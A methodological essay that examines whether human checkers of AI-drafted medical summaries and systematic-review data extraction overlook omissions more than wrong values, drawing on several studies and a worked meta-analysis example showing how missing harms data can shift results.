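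A reply to a patient also differs from an extraction table because it doesn't summarize a document. A physician can notice missing advice from medical knowledge alone. Similarly, an experienced reviewer might wonder why a table has no row for liver harm, but could not tell from knowing the drug whether the trial had a case.

### Clinicians asked to find missing facts

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that flags possible errors in AI-written medical summaries. It marks summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that look important but seem to be missing from the summary.

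Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents (consultation transcripts or hospital records). Flags appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary, and edited the summary. The researchers scored the clinicians against GPT-5's labels of which facts were missing and which sentences were "hallucinated", meaning that the source didn't support them.

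Without flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences, so omissions did not appear harder to catch. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same people looked for both kinds of error in the same documents, and the errors were real model errors.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people notice omissions. The clinicians had explicit instructions to look for missing content, which people checking an extraction table may not have. They also highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these matched a labelled omission. Judging by the averages for the two collections, the documents had roughly 90 sentences each, so highlighting 33 at random would have found more than a third of the omissions.

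The figure for hallucinated sentences has a similar problem, because one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which removes unsupported sentences whether or not the clinician noticed them. The paper doesn't give the share of sound sentences that clinicians rewrote.

The labels could also understate how well the clinicians did. GPT-5 used a reference summary to classify which missing facts were important enough to count as omissions. A clinician who saw a missing fact in the source but judged it unimportant would have been counted as overlooking it. Adverse events in a systematic review leave less room for such disagreement, provided the protocol lists which ones to collect.

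Results varied far more between the three clinicians than between the two kinds of error, on average. Without flags, the clinicians highlighted 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. A review team might therefore gain more from choosing a careful checker than from concentrating on one type of error.

### What the flags changed

Clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of omissions with the software's flags and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The software alone marked 56.7%. "Assisted coverage", which counts omissions marked by either the clinician or the software, was 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes in both conditions.

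Clinicians corrected 56% of the hallucinated sentences when they had flags and 47% when they didn't. The flags probably don't explain the difference, because within the flagged reviews, clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that the software had marked and 58% of those it hadn't.

The extra coverage also doesn't seem to have made the finished summaries more complete. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited versions, and by its labels, editing had cut the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. A checker who sees a flag for a missing item, such as the liver injury in the invented migraine trial, may therefore still not add it.

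### Missing words in radiology reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists looked for 64 planted errors in 100 Chinese emergency reports. The reports came from hospital files, not a language model, so the study measures proofreading without any effect of trust in AI. Fox and colleagues report that the radiologists caught 42% to 92% of omissions, with a mean of 61.8%.

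These omissions were easier to find than a missing row. Some were lost words, as when "no fracture" became "fracture", which left a false statement in the report. In others, the report described a finding but left it out of the conclusion. A reader could catch either kind by noticing that two parts of the report disagreed. The migraine extraction has no such clue that the liver injury is missing, because all the adverse events it lists are correct.

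Omissions weren't consistently the hardest errors. For residents, the least experienced readers, Shen and colleagues report detection rates of 25% and 50% for critical omissions, compared with 52% and 53% for all errors. But the residents caught only 33% of a miscellaneous group that included wrong dates, wrong units and punctuation mistakes, most of which are visible on the page. (The 25% falls below the range that Fox and colleagues give, possibly because it covers only critical omissions.)

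### Hospital records with hundreds of notes

Another experiment resembles data extraction in that people filled in a fixed set of fields from long documents. For *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) recruited two residents, a fellow and a medical student. Each extracted data on ten patients by hand and on another ten by correcting the output of MedGemma 3, an open-weight medical model. The median patient had about 280 notes. The software linked every extracted value to the note that supported it.

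Participants got 89% of values right with the model's help (185 of 207) and 68% by hand (142 of 207). The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

The model itself missed many values. In a separate test on 12 variables, its average sensitivity was 59.3%, but it extracted nothing for three of them and averaged 79% on the other nine. In 1.2% of cases, it supplied a value where the reference standard had none. Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that a value the model missed was "invisible to the annotator", and they leave a direct way to correct such gaps to future work.

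Even so, people did better with this incomplete extraction than without it. Neuse and colleagues suspect that people who worked by hand made many omissions too, because someone searching hundreds of notes may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention. A machine-made table with gaps can therefore still be more complete than one a person makes alone.

The study doesn't show how many of the 22 values that were still wrong after assisted review were omissions. It also left out variables with fewer than four entries, and such rare findings are the most similar to the liver injury. The reference standard came from a single clinician, who could have overlooked things too.

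### The claim that people overlook absences

None of this fits well with the common claim that clinicians checking AI-written medical notes overlook missing information more readily than wrong information. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write only that clinicians "may be less likely" to detect information that is silently absent. They suggest this as a possible effect of automation bias but don't test it. Their experiments evaluate software that finds missing facts and adds them to notes, and involve no human reviewers.

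Their reasoning is plausible for a busy clinic. A clinician can recognise a wrong statement on reading it, but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing. In the CARE study, the source was on the screen, so memory was not needed. A person checking a data extraction also has the study report, but may not open the supplement. That checker is worse placed than the clinician to notice missing data reported only in the supplement, because the clinician at least attended the consultation.

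| Study | People | Source | Omissions caught | Wrong content caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | 162 members of the public | News article, open to one group in three | Not tested | 41–81%, depending on the help |
| Patient replies, as reported by Fox and colleagues | About 20 physicians (inferred) | A patient's message | About 25–33% | About 25–33% |
| Bedi and colleagues, without flags | 3 clinicians | Transcript or hospital record, on screen | 50% | 47% |
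| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | The rest of the same report | 42–92% | 52–94% of all errors |
| Neuse and colleagues | 4 clinicians and trainees | About 280 notes per patient | Not separated | Not separated |

In the studies that allow a comparison between omissions and commissions, the source was short or already in front of the reader. A longer source mainly adds to the work of finding omissions, but none of these experiments varied the source's length, so they can't show how quickly the rates for the two kinds of error would diverge for a trial report with a large supplement.

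Replacing Scotland with Alberta is also a more obvious mistake than changing 54 responders to 45, so people may catch fewer wrong values in real extractions than they did in the CSIRO experiment. That would narrow any gap between how often people catch wrong items and how often they catch missing ones, though a long source would widen it.

Fox and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry they found in model judges appears to be characteristic of machines rather than of review in general, but they stress that they ran no human baseline and that the comparison is only indicative. In some of the word-list tests, models caught wrong items six or seven times as often as missing ones. The human evidence probably rules out a gap that large, but people could still have a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points, which would matter to a review.

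### How equal catch rates can leave mostly omissions

A checker who catches the same share of each kind of error leaves the machine's balance between them unchanged, and that balance can be very uneven. In the first session of the sepsis-guideline audit, three models missed 224 outcome values and gave 22 that were incorrect or fabricated. Suppose a checker catches 30% of each, roughly what the physicians managed with the patient replies:

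- Omissions left: 224 × 0.7 ≈ 157
- Wrong values left: 22 × 0.7 ≈ 15

About ten omissions remain for every wrong value, as before. If the checker still caught only 30% of the wrong values, they would have to catch 93% of the omissions to leave no more omissions than wrong values.

The same arithmetic may partly explain the common belief about clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. People who repeatedly find omissions in notes that a clinician has approved could easily blame the clinician's attention, when the software made more omissions than other errors. The audits relied on people to find the errors, so if people do overlook omissions, the true shares are higher.

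The balance reverses when a model's errors are mostly wrong answers, as the public health pipeline's were.

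## Machine extraction with human checking in working reviews

The largest comparison in working reviews found that omissions were the most common error left in tables that Claude had drafted and a person had checked. Omissions were also the most common error in tables made entirely by people, which had slightly more of them. The study counted errors only after checking, so it can't show whether checkers are worse at finding omissions than wrong values. In smaller user studies, people extracted data faster and more accurately with a model's draft, but those studies don't separate missing values from wrong ones in the checked tables.

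### Six reviews, each extracted twice

Gartlehner and colleagues ran a "study within reviews", which tests a method inside reviews that teams are doing anyway. The six reviews covered bereavement care, hospital-acquired infections, nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery, tobacco use among young people, the prevention of mental disorders in children, and counselling to prevent cardiovascular disease. They supplied 9,341 data items from 63 studies. More than a third of the items came from just seven studies in the counselling review.

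Two teams extracted data from every study. In the human-only team, one investigator extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI-assisted team, Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. In slides presented in October 2024, Gartlehner described the checker's job in both teams as validating "completeness and accuracy", so the checkers were supposed to look for missing data as well as wrong values.

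Adjudicators then compared the two tables without knowing which team had made each one. One adjudicator judged whether the entries agreed, consulted the original articles, and recorded which entries were wrong and how serious the errors were. Another reviewed every disagreement, and a third settled any differences between the first two.

| Measure | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all items, including those correctly left as not reported) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
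| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error was one that could lead to a false conclusion if left uncorrected. The two teams made major errors about equally often, so the AI-assisted team's advantage was mostly in less serious errors.

The difference in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the AI-assisted team, 90.4% to 91.6%, is about what it would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but a team that overlooks one supplement can miss many items at once. Error rates also varied much more between reviews than between teams. In early results from two reviews, the AI-assisted team had errors in 5.5% of items in one and 13.6% in the other, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% for the human-only team.

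The time saved also varied. According to Gartlehner's slides from a March 2025 presentation, the AI-assisted team was faster in five of the six reviews but slower in the nerve-block review, where it took a median of 85 minutes per study compared with 60. In the counselling review, it took 106 minutes compared with 184. Studies in that review averaged 466 items each, so 106 minutes is roughly 14 seconds per item, including any time spent reading the report.

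### Separating missing values from wrong ones

Sensitivity and positive predictive value seem to give the number of errors of each kind. Take 1,000 items that the study reports contain. With AI assistance:

- Items not correctly extracted: 1,000 − 894 = 106
- False entries: 894 / 0.992 − 894 ≈ 7

The same calculation for the human-only team gives 135 and 10. If the larger numbers were all omissions, both teams would have left about 14 or 15 items missing for every wrong one.

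But the larger numbers also include wrong values. A Canadian protocol for a similar study, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), draws its outcome definitions partly from Gartlehner's paper. The protocol counts an item as a false negative if the extractor marked it as absent or extracted it incorrectly. Only a value entered where the study reported none is a false positive. Under these rules, copying 45 responders instead of 54 lowers sensitivity but does not count against positive predictive value.

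The breakdown of errors in Gartlehner's March 2025 slides supports this reading. The table converts the percentages into errors per 1,000 items on the forms, including items that the studies didn't report.

| Error | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 55 | 65 |
| Data in the wrong place | 18 | 19 |
| Incorrect calculation | 7 | 9 |
| Fabricated data | 8 | 5 |
| Errors not in the breakdown | 2 | 12 |
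| All errors | 90 | 110 |

With AI assistance, 33 items per 1,000 were misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated, and at most 910 were correct. If all 33 had counted as false positives, the positive predictive value would have been at most 910 / (910 + 33), or 96.5%. The published figure is 99.2%, so most of the 33 must have counted against sensitivity instead.

In the corrected example, omissions still outnumber the other errors, but by less than two to one. They made up about 69% of the errors that lower sensitivity in the AI-assisted team and 70% in the human-only team. For every 1,000 items in the study reports, the AI-assisted tables had roughly 73 missing values, 33 wrong ones and 7 invented ones. The human-only tables had about 94, 41 and 10. These counts assume that the errors outside the breakdown were of the same kinds as the rest.

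In this study, the AI-assisted team, in which a person checked a machine's draft, missed ten fewer items per 1,000 than the team of two people working in sequence. The rest of its advantage came from errors that the breakdown doesn't classify. Both teams had 33 misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated values per 1,000 items, though slightly more of the AI-assisted team's were fabricated.

### Gaps that both teams left

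The true number of omissions is probably higher than these figures. Adjudicators went back to the publications only when the two tables disagreed, so if both teams made the same error, it could pass as correct.

Counting errors only where two teams' tables disagree is more likely to hide omissions than wrong values. If both teams misread a table of event counts, one may enter 45 and the other 53, and the disagreement reveals the errors. But if both overlook an adverse event in a supplement, their tables agree and nobody records an error.

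The review teams also set the data items in advance, so this study, like most of the audits, could not detect missing rows. In the example prompt in his slides, Gartlehner tells the model to record any item it can't find as "not reported", so many of its omissions were probably false "not reported" entries.

The tables disagreed on 22.8% of items, or about 2,130. Some of these differences weren't errors. In an example from the October 2024 slides, one team extracted results for everyone randomised and the other extracted results only for people who followed the protocol, because the definition of the item was vague. The two teams' error rates add up to 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of items, or about 260, the tables differed but the adjudicators must have decided that neither team was wrong.

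### Whether the machine caused the omissions

The human-only tables are the best evidence against blaming the model for the missing data. Omissions made up a similar share of errors in both teams, and the team working without AI made more of them. A reader who saw only the AI-assisted tables might have concluded that checkers relied on the model and stopped looking for missing data.

The human-only team also gave its checker a completed table, so its results don't show how many items a person would miss when reading the study report without seeing anyone else's extraction. The comparison suggests that a machine's table is no more likely than a colleague's to discourage checkers from searching the report, but it can't rule out that both do.

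Double extraction comes closer to the missing comparison, because the two extractors work independently. In 2006, Buscemi and others published the comparison that Saldanha's team cited, in which checking left about 20% more errors than double extraction. Tianjing Li and others reported the results of Saldanha's trial in 2019. Gartlehner's slides draw on these two papers and two others for the following ranges:

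| Method | Proportion of errors |
|---|---|
| One person extracts | 34–36% |
| One person extracts, another checks | 16–24% |
| Two people extract independently | 14–16% |

Checking a colleague's table clearly helps, and at its best it comes close to double extraction. But the ranges don't separate omissions from wrong values, so they can't show whether double extraction does better because it finds more missing items.

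Two people who each extract the data should together miss fewer items than one person would. If each misses 10% of the items in a report, independently of the other, both would miss only 1%, and comparing their tables would reveal the items that only one of them missed. In practice, two people tend to miss the same hard-to-find items, so the benefit would be smaller.

The ranges also don't show how AI-assisted extraction compares with double extraction. Gartlehner's human-only team had errors in 11.0% of items, which is below the range for double extraction, even though that team checked its extractions instead of doing them twice. Differences in the forms, the studies and the definition of an error probably explain more of this gap than the skill of the extractors. Researchers would have to run both methods on the same studies to find out whether a model and a checker can replace two independent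 extractors.

### What the checkers started with

Gartlehner and colleagues do not report how many errors of each kind Claude made before the human check. Checkers who performed very differently could have produced the same final table. The three cases below use hypothetical figures, but all end with the observed 55 missed items and 33 misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated values per 1,000.

| Errors in the model's draft | Omissions caught | Wrong values caught |
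|---|---|---|
| 110 missed, 66 wrong | 50% | 50% |
| 60 missed, 165 wrong | 8% | 80% |
| 275 missed, 41 wrong | 80% | 20% |

The hypothesis about checkers is true in the second case, false in the first and reversed in the third. The real draft could have resembled any of them. Checkers can also introduce errors by changing a correct value or deleting a real one, so the number of errors left can exceed the number they missed.

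The earlier test of Claude 2 can't supply the missing figures. In that test, the model omitted 25 per 1,000 items before any checking, fewer than the 55 per 1,000 still missing after checking in the working reviews. This is probably because the test was easier. It used only drug trials, while four of the six working reviews included non-randomised studies.

A crude comparison between studies of people gives slightly more support to the hypothesis. In the experiment that Mathes and colleagues summarised, human extractors entered inaccurate values more often than they omitted items. After a second person had checked Gartlehner's human-only tables, 3.3% of items were misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated and 6.5% were missing. We would expect this reversal if checkers removed more wrong values than omissions, but it could just as easily come from differences in the studies, forms and scoring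 rules. It is weak evidence without a comparison on the same material.

### User studies of TrialMind and LEADS

Two small studies by overlapping teams measured accuracy and time for people working with and without a model's extraction. In both studies, the people with the extraction did better.

The earlier one, *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), tested TrialMind, a system that uses language models to search for studies, screen them and extract their data. Two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected TrialMind's extraction for five others. With TrialMind, accuracy was 23.5% higher on average and the work took 63.4% less time. The difference in accuracy was smallest for study design, which is often in the abstract and easy for people to find unaided.

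The paper doesn't report how many of the participants' remaining errors were omissions, but it does classify TrialMind's own errors in a separate test on study results. These were almost evenly split between wrong or invented values (39) and missing ones (37). Of the 39, 36 were inaccurate extractions and 3 were invented. Of the 37 missing values, the system failed to extract 27, and the other 10 were not in the document it received, for example because they were in an appendix.

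Gartlehner's study lacks these counts, and TrialMind's user study does not include the corresponding counts after checking. TrialMind links extracted values to the source text, and Wang and colleagues found the invented values easy to spot because they had no reference. The links do not help in this way with the ten values that were not in the document.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced and tested LEADS, a smaller model trained specifically for systematic reviews. Two medical researchers each received 90 trial publications, with four extraction tasks per publication covering study characteristics, treatment groups, participants and results. They did half of these 360 tasks with LEADS's output and half without it. Accuracy was 85% with LEADS and 80% without, and the average time per task fell from 113.9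 to 83.3 seconds.

Participants seem to have corrected much of LEADS's output. In a separate manual check, LEADS alone extracted 66.2% of study characteristics and 56.7% of trial results correctly. If its output in the user study was similarly accurate, participants could not have reached 85% by accepting it unchanged. They said that even imperfect output helped them find the relevant part of the paper.

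Using LEADS may also lead reviewers to miss unexpected results. Participants without it spent much of their time reading the whole paper, which is slower for filling in a known field but may be the only way to come across such results. The study gave participants predefined fields, so it measured the time saved by reading less but could not measure any adverse events or subgroup results missed as a consequence.

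Each study had only two participants, so one unusually careful or careless person could have changed the results. Neither study used double extraction as the comparison.

### Other measures of speed and invention

When a model extracts the data, checking can take much longer than extraction. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports an average of 4.5 minutes per article for the model alone, 64.5 minutes when a person verified its work, and about 240 minutes for human extraction. To save more time, a review team would therefore have to shorten verification.

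The abstract reports 98.2% precision and 96.6% recall for the model alone, across 117,889 data points. It doesn't report either figure after verification, so it's unclear how much the extra hour improved the data. A checker could have spent it confirming thousands of correct values and found few of the missing ones, or could have found most of the wrong and missing values.

Elicit, which makes the extraction tool of the same name, cites a randomised non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The company says that across 5,100 data points its tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0%, matching that of experienced human reviewers. If the tool extracted all those points, about 51 would be hallucinations.

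The company's announcement gives no omission rate, so the result is compatible with either a very complete table or one with many gaps.

### A comparison that keeps the model's draft

The Canadian protocol, posted in June 2026, comes closer to measuring what checkers change. The researchers plan to extract data from 100 randomised trials in children. In one team, one person will extract the data and a second will verify them. In the other, one person will prompt Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a second will verify its output. Each form has 70 data items.

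The researchers will identify relevant supplements beforehand and upload them to the model with the article. This removes one common cause of missing data, although the model and the checker could still overlook something in a supplement. The results may therefore not apply to teams that give a model only the main article.

Unlike Gartlehner's paper, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* includes a plan to analyse the model's output from before human verification. The analysis is meant to test whether Claude can correct its own errors, but the same records could also show how well people corrected them.

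The planned analysis would miss much of this information because it concentrates on items where the two teams' final tables disagree. Suppose Claude omits the number of people who stopped treatment, its checker adds the correct number, and the human-only team also finds it. The final tables then agree, so the study does not plan to examine that item. The same will be true of many other omissions and wrong values that checkers catch.

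The planned measures also mix the two kinds of error. Wrong values will lower sensitivity, as they did in Gartlehner's study, and the adjudicator will grade errors by severity instead of sorting them into omissions and commissions. If an extractor gets the primary outcome wrong, the researchers won't count the resulting errors in that outcome's timing and estimate. This sensibly avoids counting one mistake several times, but a missing outcome may then count as a single error even if several results are missing as a consequence.

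The researchers could get much closer to a direct test by comparing both Claude's draft and the checked table with a reference standard based on a full reading of the article and supplement. The comparison would include the items on which the two teams agree.

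## What missing outcomes and harms do to a review's results

Researchers who re-extracted the data in published reviews found errors in most of the reviews, but correcting them usually changed the pooled result little. Results for harms are more sensitive to errors than results for other outcomes, because serious harms are rare and a few events can decide the result. The re-extraction studies mostly checked numbers that a review had used, so they provide less evidence about harms that a review wrongly omitted.

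### Errors in published reviews of adverse events

*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) covers 201 systematic reviews of harms, with 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 randomised trials. Four researchers tried to reproduce the event counts and group sizes the reviews had used from the original articles, supplements, trial registries and company websites.

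The data for 1,762 trials (17%) could not be reproduced. Two-thirds of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews had at least one such error, although 83% of the review teams said two people had extracted the data.

| Error | Trials | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 867 (49.2%) | The number was wrong, for example because of a typing error |
| Ambiguous | 526 (29.9%) | The researchers couldn't tell where the number came from |
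| Zero assumption | 221 (12.5%) | The trial didn't report the outcome, and the reviewers entered no events |
| Misidentification | 115 (6.5%) | The reviewers wrongly left a trial out, wrongly included it or counted it twice |
| Mismatching | 33 (1.9%) | The numbers were right but in the wrong groups |

Omissions make up only part of the misidentification class, but they are not necessarily rare. Xu and colleagues started from the meta-analyses that each review had published, so their error count could not include harms that the reviewers never analysed.

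Xu and colleagues corrected 288 meta-analyses that had errors, but no ambiguous ones, to see how much the errors mattered. The effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of them and by at least 50% in 13. It changed direction in 10 (3.5%). Nineteen (6.6%) changed statistical significance, with about half gaining it and half losing it. Only 16 of the 288 had misidentification as their only type of error, too few to show whether leaving out a trial does more or less damage than entering a wrong number.

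### Other re-extractions, including AI-assisted reviews

In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) had two experienced reviewers repeat one meta-analysis from each of ten reviews without seeing the original results. The two sets of extracted data differed in 27 places. Nine differences came from software, seven from reading values off graphs, and seven from the original reviewers not explaining which of several results to use. Only three were clear errors by the original reviewers.

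In eight of the ten meta-analyses, the new estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. One differed in statistical significance because of a mix-up over whether a study was eligible. After the team corrected its own mistakes, five still differed by more than 10%, but none differed in direction or significance.

These ten reviews were unusually well reported, and the team repeated only the first meta-analysis in each. Hamilton and colleagues also describe a less reassuring study by Ford and others, who repeated 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. The original reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials, wrongly included 35 and made 80 extraction errors. Correcting all of these mistakes reversed the statistical significance of four results.

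*Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* uses a better design for finding omissions. The researchers extracted every relevant result from 246 studies without knowing which ones the earlier meta-analyses had used, so their list did not depend on anyone else's table. The outcome was "(mostly) good news", according to the paper's subtitle, but the paper concerns animals' sexual signals, not clinical harms.

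Hamilton and colleagues say that AI-supported reviews still need tests of this kind. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, an AI system called otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analyses from one issue of Cochrane reviews, and two people verified its output. Results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. But the system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, so the new studies could explain the changes.

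*An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* describes a more typical check. Two people examined 1,075 extracted fields, including sample sizes and effect estimates, and judged 92.8% of them accurate. As in most of the audits, a result that had no field could not be counted as missing.

### Unreported harms entered as zero

Xu and colleagues describe one zero assumption error in a meta-analysis of severe infections. The reviewers recorded no events in either group of a trial that had not reported any outcome meeting their definition of severe infection. They had apparently taken the lack of a report to mean that nobody had a severe infection.

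A false zero is an error of commission, but it arises from missing data, so no passage in the report contradicts it. The checker has to search the whole report, as with a false "not reported".

The assumption is sometimes right. Strikić and Pranić (2026), in *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, compared the articles on 68 trials of COVID-19 treatments with the trials' entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. All 68 entries gave the number of deaths, and 21 of them gave it as zero. Of the articles, 42 reported deaths, 12 reported zero deaths and 14 gave no figure. (The abstract puts the last number at 11.)

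Of the 14 trials whose articles gave no figure for deaths, nine had no deaths and five had at least one, assuming the articles that gave a figure agreed with the registry on whether anyone had died. Entering zero for all 14 would then have been wrong about a third of the time. Strikić and Pranić counted deaths as zero only where a source stated it, and treated everything else as missing.

*Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* pools, for each adverse event, only the studies that report it. This avoids false zeros, but if the excluded studies had no events, the pooled result will make the harm look more common than it was.

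### Why harms and later time points go missing

A trial can record far more harms than reviewers expect to extract. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) examined a trial of quetiapine for bipolar depression. The trial's clinical study report, a long document that manufacturers often write for regulators, listed 316 different adverse events.

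The same event can also have several names. *Harms in Systematic Reviews Paper 3* (Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found 167 names for harms in 70 reviews of the drug gabapentin. Grouping these names under a standard medical dictionary left 97 different harms. For instance, "drowsiness", "sedation" and "somnolence" all belong under one term. If an extraction puts them in separate rows, every row can be correct while the count for somnolence is too low. A checker can't fix this by adding the rows, because one patient may appear in several of them.

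Harms have no fixed place in an article, either. Camasso, Herring and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials*, looked for adverse events in articles on 92 trials of knee replacement. They found none in 33 articles. In the rest, they found adverse events in the results text of 56 articles, a table or figure in 24, the discussion in seven and a supplement in three. A checker who read only the tables would have missed many of them.

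Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2013) note in *An empirical investigation of the potential impact of selective inclusion of results* that a trial report may give one outcome on several instruments and at several time points. If a form's only row for pain is for pain at 12 weeks, a checker who works through the form has no reason to look for pain at 24 weeks or pain in women alone.

### What an empty cell can mean

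An empty cell for liver injury could have any of these causes:

| Cause | What is in the article and its supplement |
|---|---|
| Nobody had a liver injury, and the trialists didn't mention it | Nothing |
| Someone had one, and the trialists left it out | Nothing |
| The trialists reported it in a form that the review can't use | A result, but not the one the form asks for |
| The reviewers decided not to collect it | A usable number |
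| The extractor overlooked it | A usable number |

Published articles on trials often leave out adverse events. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, reviewed comparisons between articles and unpublished documents on the same trials. A median of 46% of the articles had information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents. Anyone relying on the articles alone would have missed a median of 64% of the events.

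In the working reviews that used Claude, by contrast, about 5.5% of items were still missing after a person had checked the tables. The two figures measure different things, and the 5.5% leaves out harms that had no row in the tables. Still, trialists may well omit more harms than extractors do, and even a perfect extraction of the article would not recover the harms that trialists left out of it.

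Some omissions follow a rule. The published sources on the quetiapine trial that stated a rule reported only adverse events that affected at least 10% of the quetiapine group and were twice as common as on placebo. Five of the 316 events qualified. The liver injury in the invented migraine trial affected one person in 120, so this rule would have excluded it.

A meta-analysis can end up with no data at all when trials report an outcome in an unusable form. *Caveat emptor* describes a review of ways to control inflammation after cataract surgery. None of the 48 eligible trials contributed to the meta-analysis, because they had measured and summarised inflammation in incompatible ways. An extractor could correctly report that all 48 lacked the required result.

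A review's results also depend on which harms the reviewers choose to cover. Qureshi and colleagues found 18 pairs of gabapentin reviews that relied largely on the same reports. When both reviews in a pair pooled the same harm, their estimates were usually similar, but they often covered different harms. More than half of the 97 harms appeared in only one of the 70 reviews. Two reviews with similar estimates could therefore give readers different ideas of what the drug does.

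Reviewers can make the wrong correction if they mistake why an outcome is missing. *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review* explains how to judge whether trialists withheld an outcome because of its result. It also summarises a study in which more than a third of Cochrane reviews included at least one trial suspected of this. Nearly a fifth of the statistically significant results for a primary outcome would have lost significance after adjustment for this bias. If the extractor had overlooked the outcome, reviewers could suspect the trialists and adjust for a bias that doesn't exist, even though the number they need is in the article.

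### Five trials, two of them without harms

Suppose a review includes five trials of a drug, each with 500 people on the drug and 500 on placebo. The numbers with a serious adverse event are:

| Trial | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 22 |

All the groups are the same size, so adding up the columns is a reasonable way to pool the trials. The risk ratio, which is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, is (40 / 2,500) / (22 / 2,500) = 1.82. Its 95% confidence interval comes from the logarithm of that ratio:

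ln(1.82) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 − 1/2,500 + 1/22 − 1/2,500)

Converting back gives an interval of 1.08 to 3.05. All of it is above 1, so the review would report that the drug increases serious adverse events.

Now suppose trials A and B report their harms only in supplements, which neither the model nor the checker opens. The table shows the results of this mistake and several others.

| Data in the review | Events, drug and placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Extra events per 1,000 people |
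|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40 and 22 | 1.82 (1.08 to 3.05) | 7.2 |
| A and B never extracted | 24 and 14 | 1.71 (0.89 to 3.30) | 6.7 |
| A and B entered as zero | 24 and 14 | 1.71 (0.89 to 3.31) | 4.0 |
| Four events on the drug overlooked | 36 and 22 | 1.64 (0.97 to 2.77) | 5.6 |
| D entered as 5 instead of 10 on the drug | 35 and 22 | 1.59 (0.94 to 2.70) | 5.2 |
| C entered as 40 instead of 4 on the drug | 76 and 22 | 3.45 (2.16 to 5.53) | 21.6 |

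Losing A and B hardly changes the estimate, but the interval now includes 1. The review would probably report no significant difference in serious adverse events, and many readers would take that to mean the drug is safe.

The typing error in trial C has a much larger effect, but people are also much more likely to notice it. A forest plot shows each trial's estimate on its own line, so readers could see that trial C has a risk ratio of 10 while the other four have a ratio of 2. It would also show 8% of people on the drug having a serious event in trial C, compared with 2% or less in every other trial. If A and B are missing instead, the plot shows three unremarkable trials. A careful reader might notice that two trials are missing, but couldn't tell whether those trials didn't report harms or the reviewers didn't extract them.

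The false zeros barely change the risk ratio here, but they reduce the absolute difference from 7.2 extra events per 1,000 people to 4.0. Xu and colleagues expect such errors to pull results towards no effect when the groups are of similar size. How far the results shift depends on the method, because some methods for pooling ratios ignore trials with no events in either group.

If A and B really had no events, 4.0 would be correct, and leaving them out would overstate the harm at 6.7. Reviewers can't choose between the two estimates without knowing why the cells were empty.

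### Harmless, imprecise or biased

An omission is harmless if nothing in the review depends on the missing item, or if the reviewers can work it out from other data. Leaving out a trial with no events in either group may also make no difference, if the meta-analysis method would have excluded that trial.

If the chance of missing an item doesn't depend on its value, omissions mainly make the estimate less precise. Trials A and B had a risk ratio of 2, close to the overall figure, so losing them mostly widened the confidence interval. Golder and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 real meta-analyses of harms, where adding unpublished data narrowed the interval in 15. Three results became statistically significant and one lost significance. They warn against concluding from so few examples that missing data rarely change a result.

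Bias arises when the missing items differ systematically from the rest. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found 13 serious adverse events in registry entries but nine in the corresponding articles. All four missing events happened to people in the MDMA groups. They included a fainting episode, a case of suicidal behaviour and a broken collarbone. The drug may not have caused them, but leaving them out can only make the comparison look better for MDMA.

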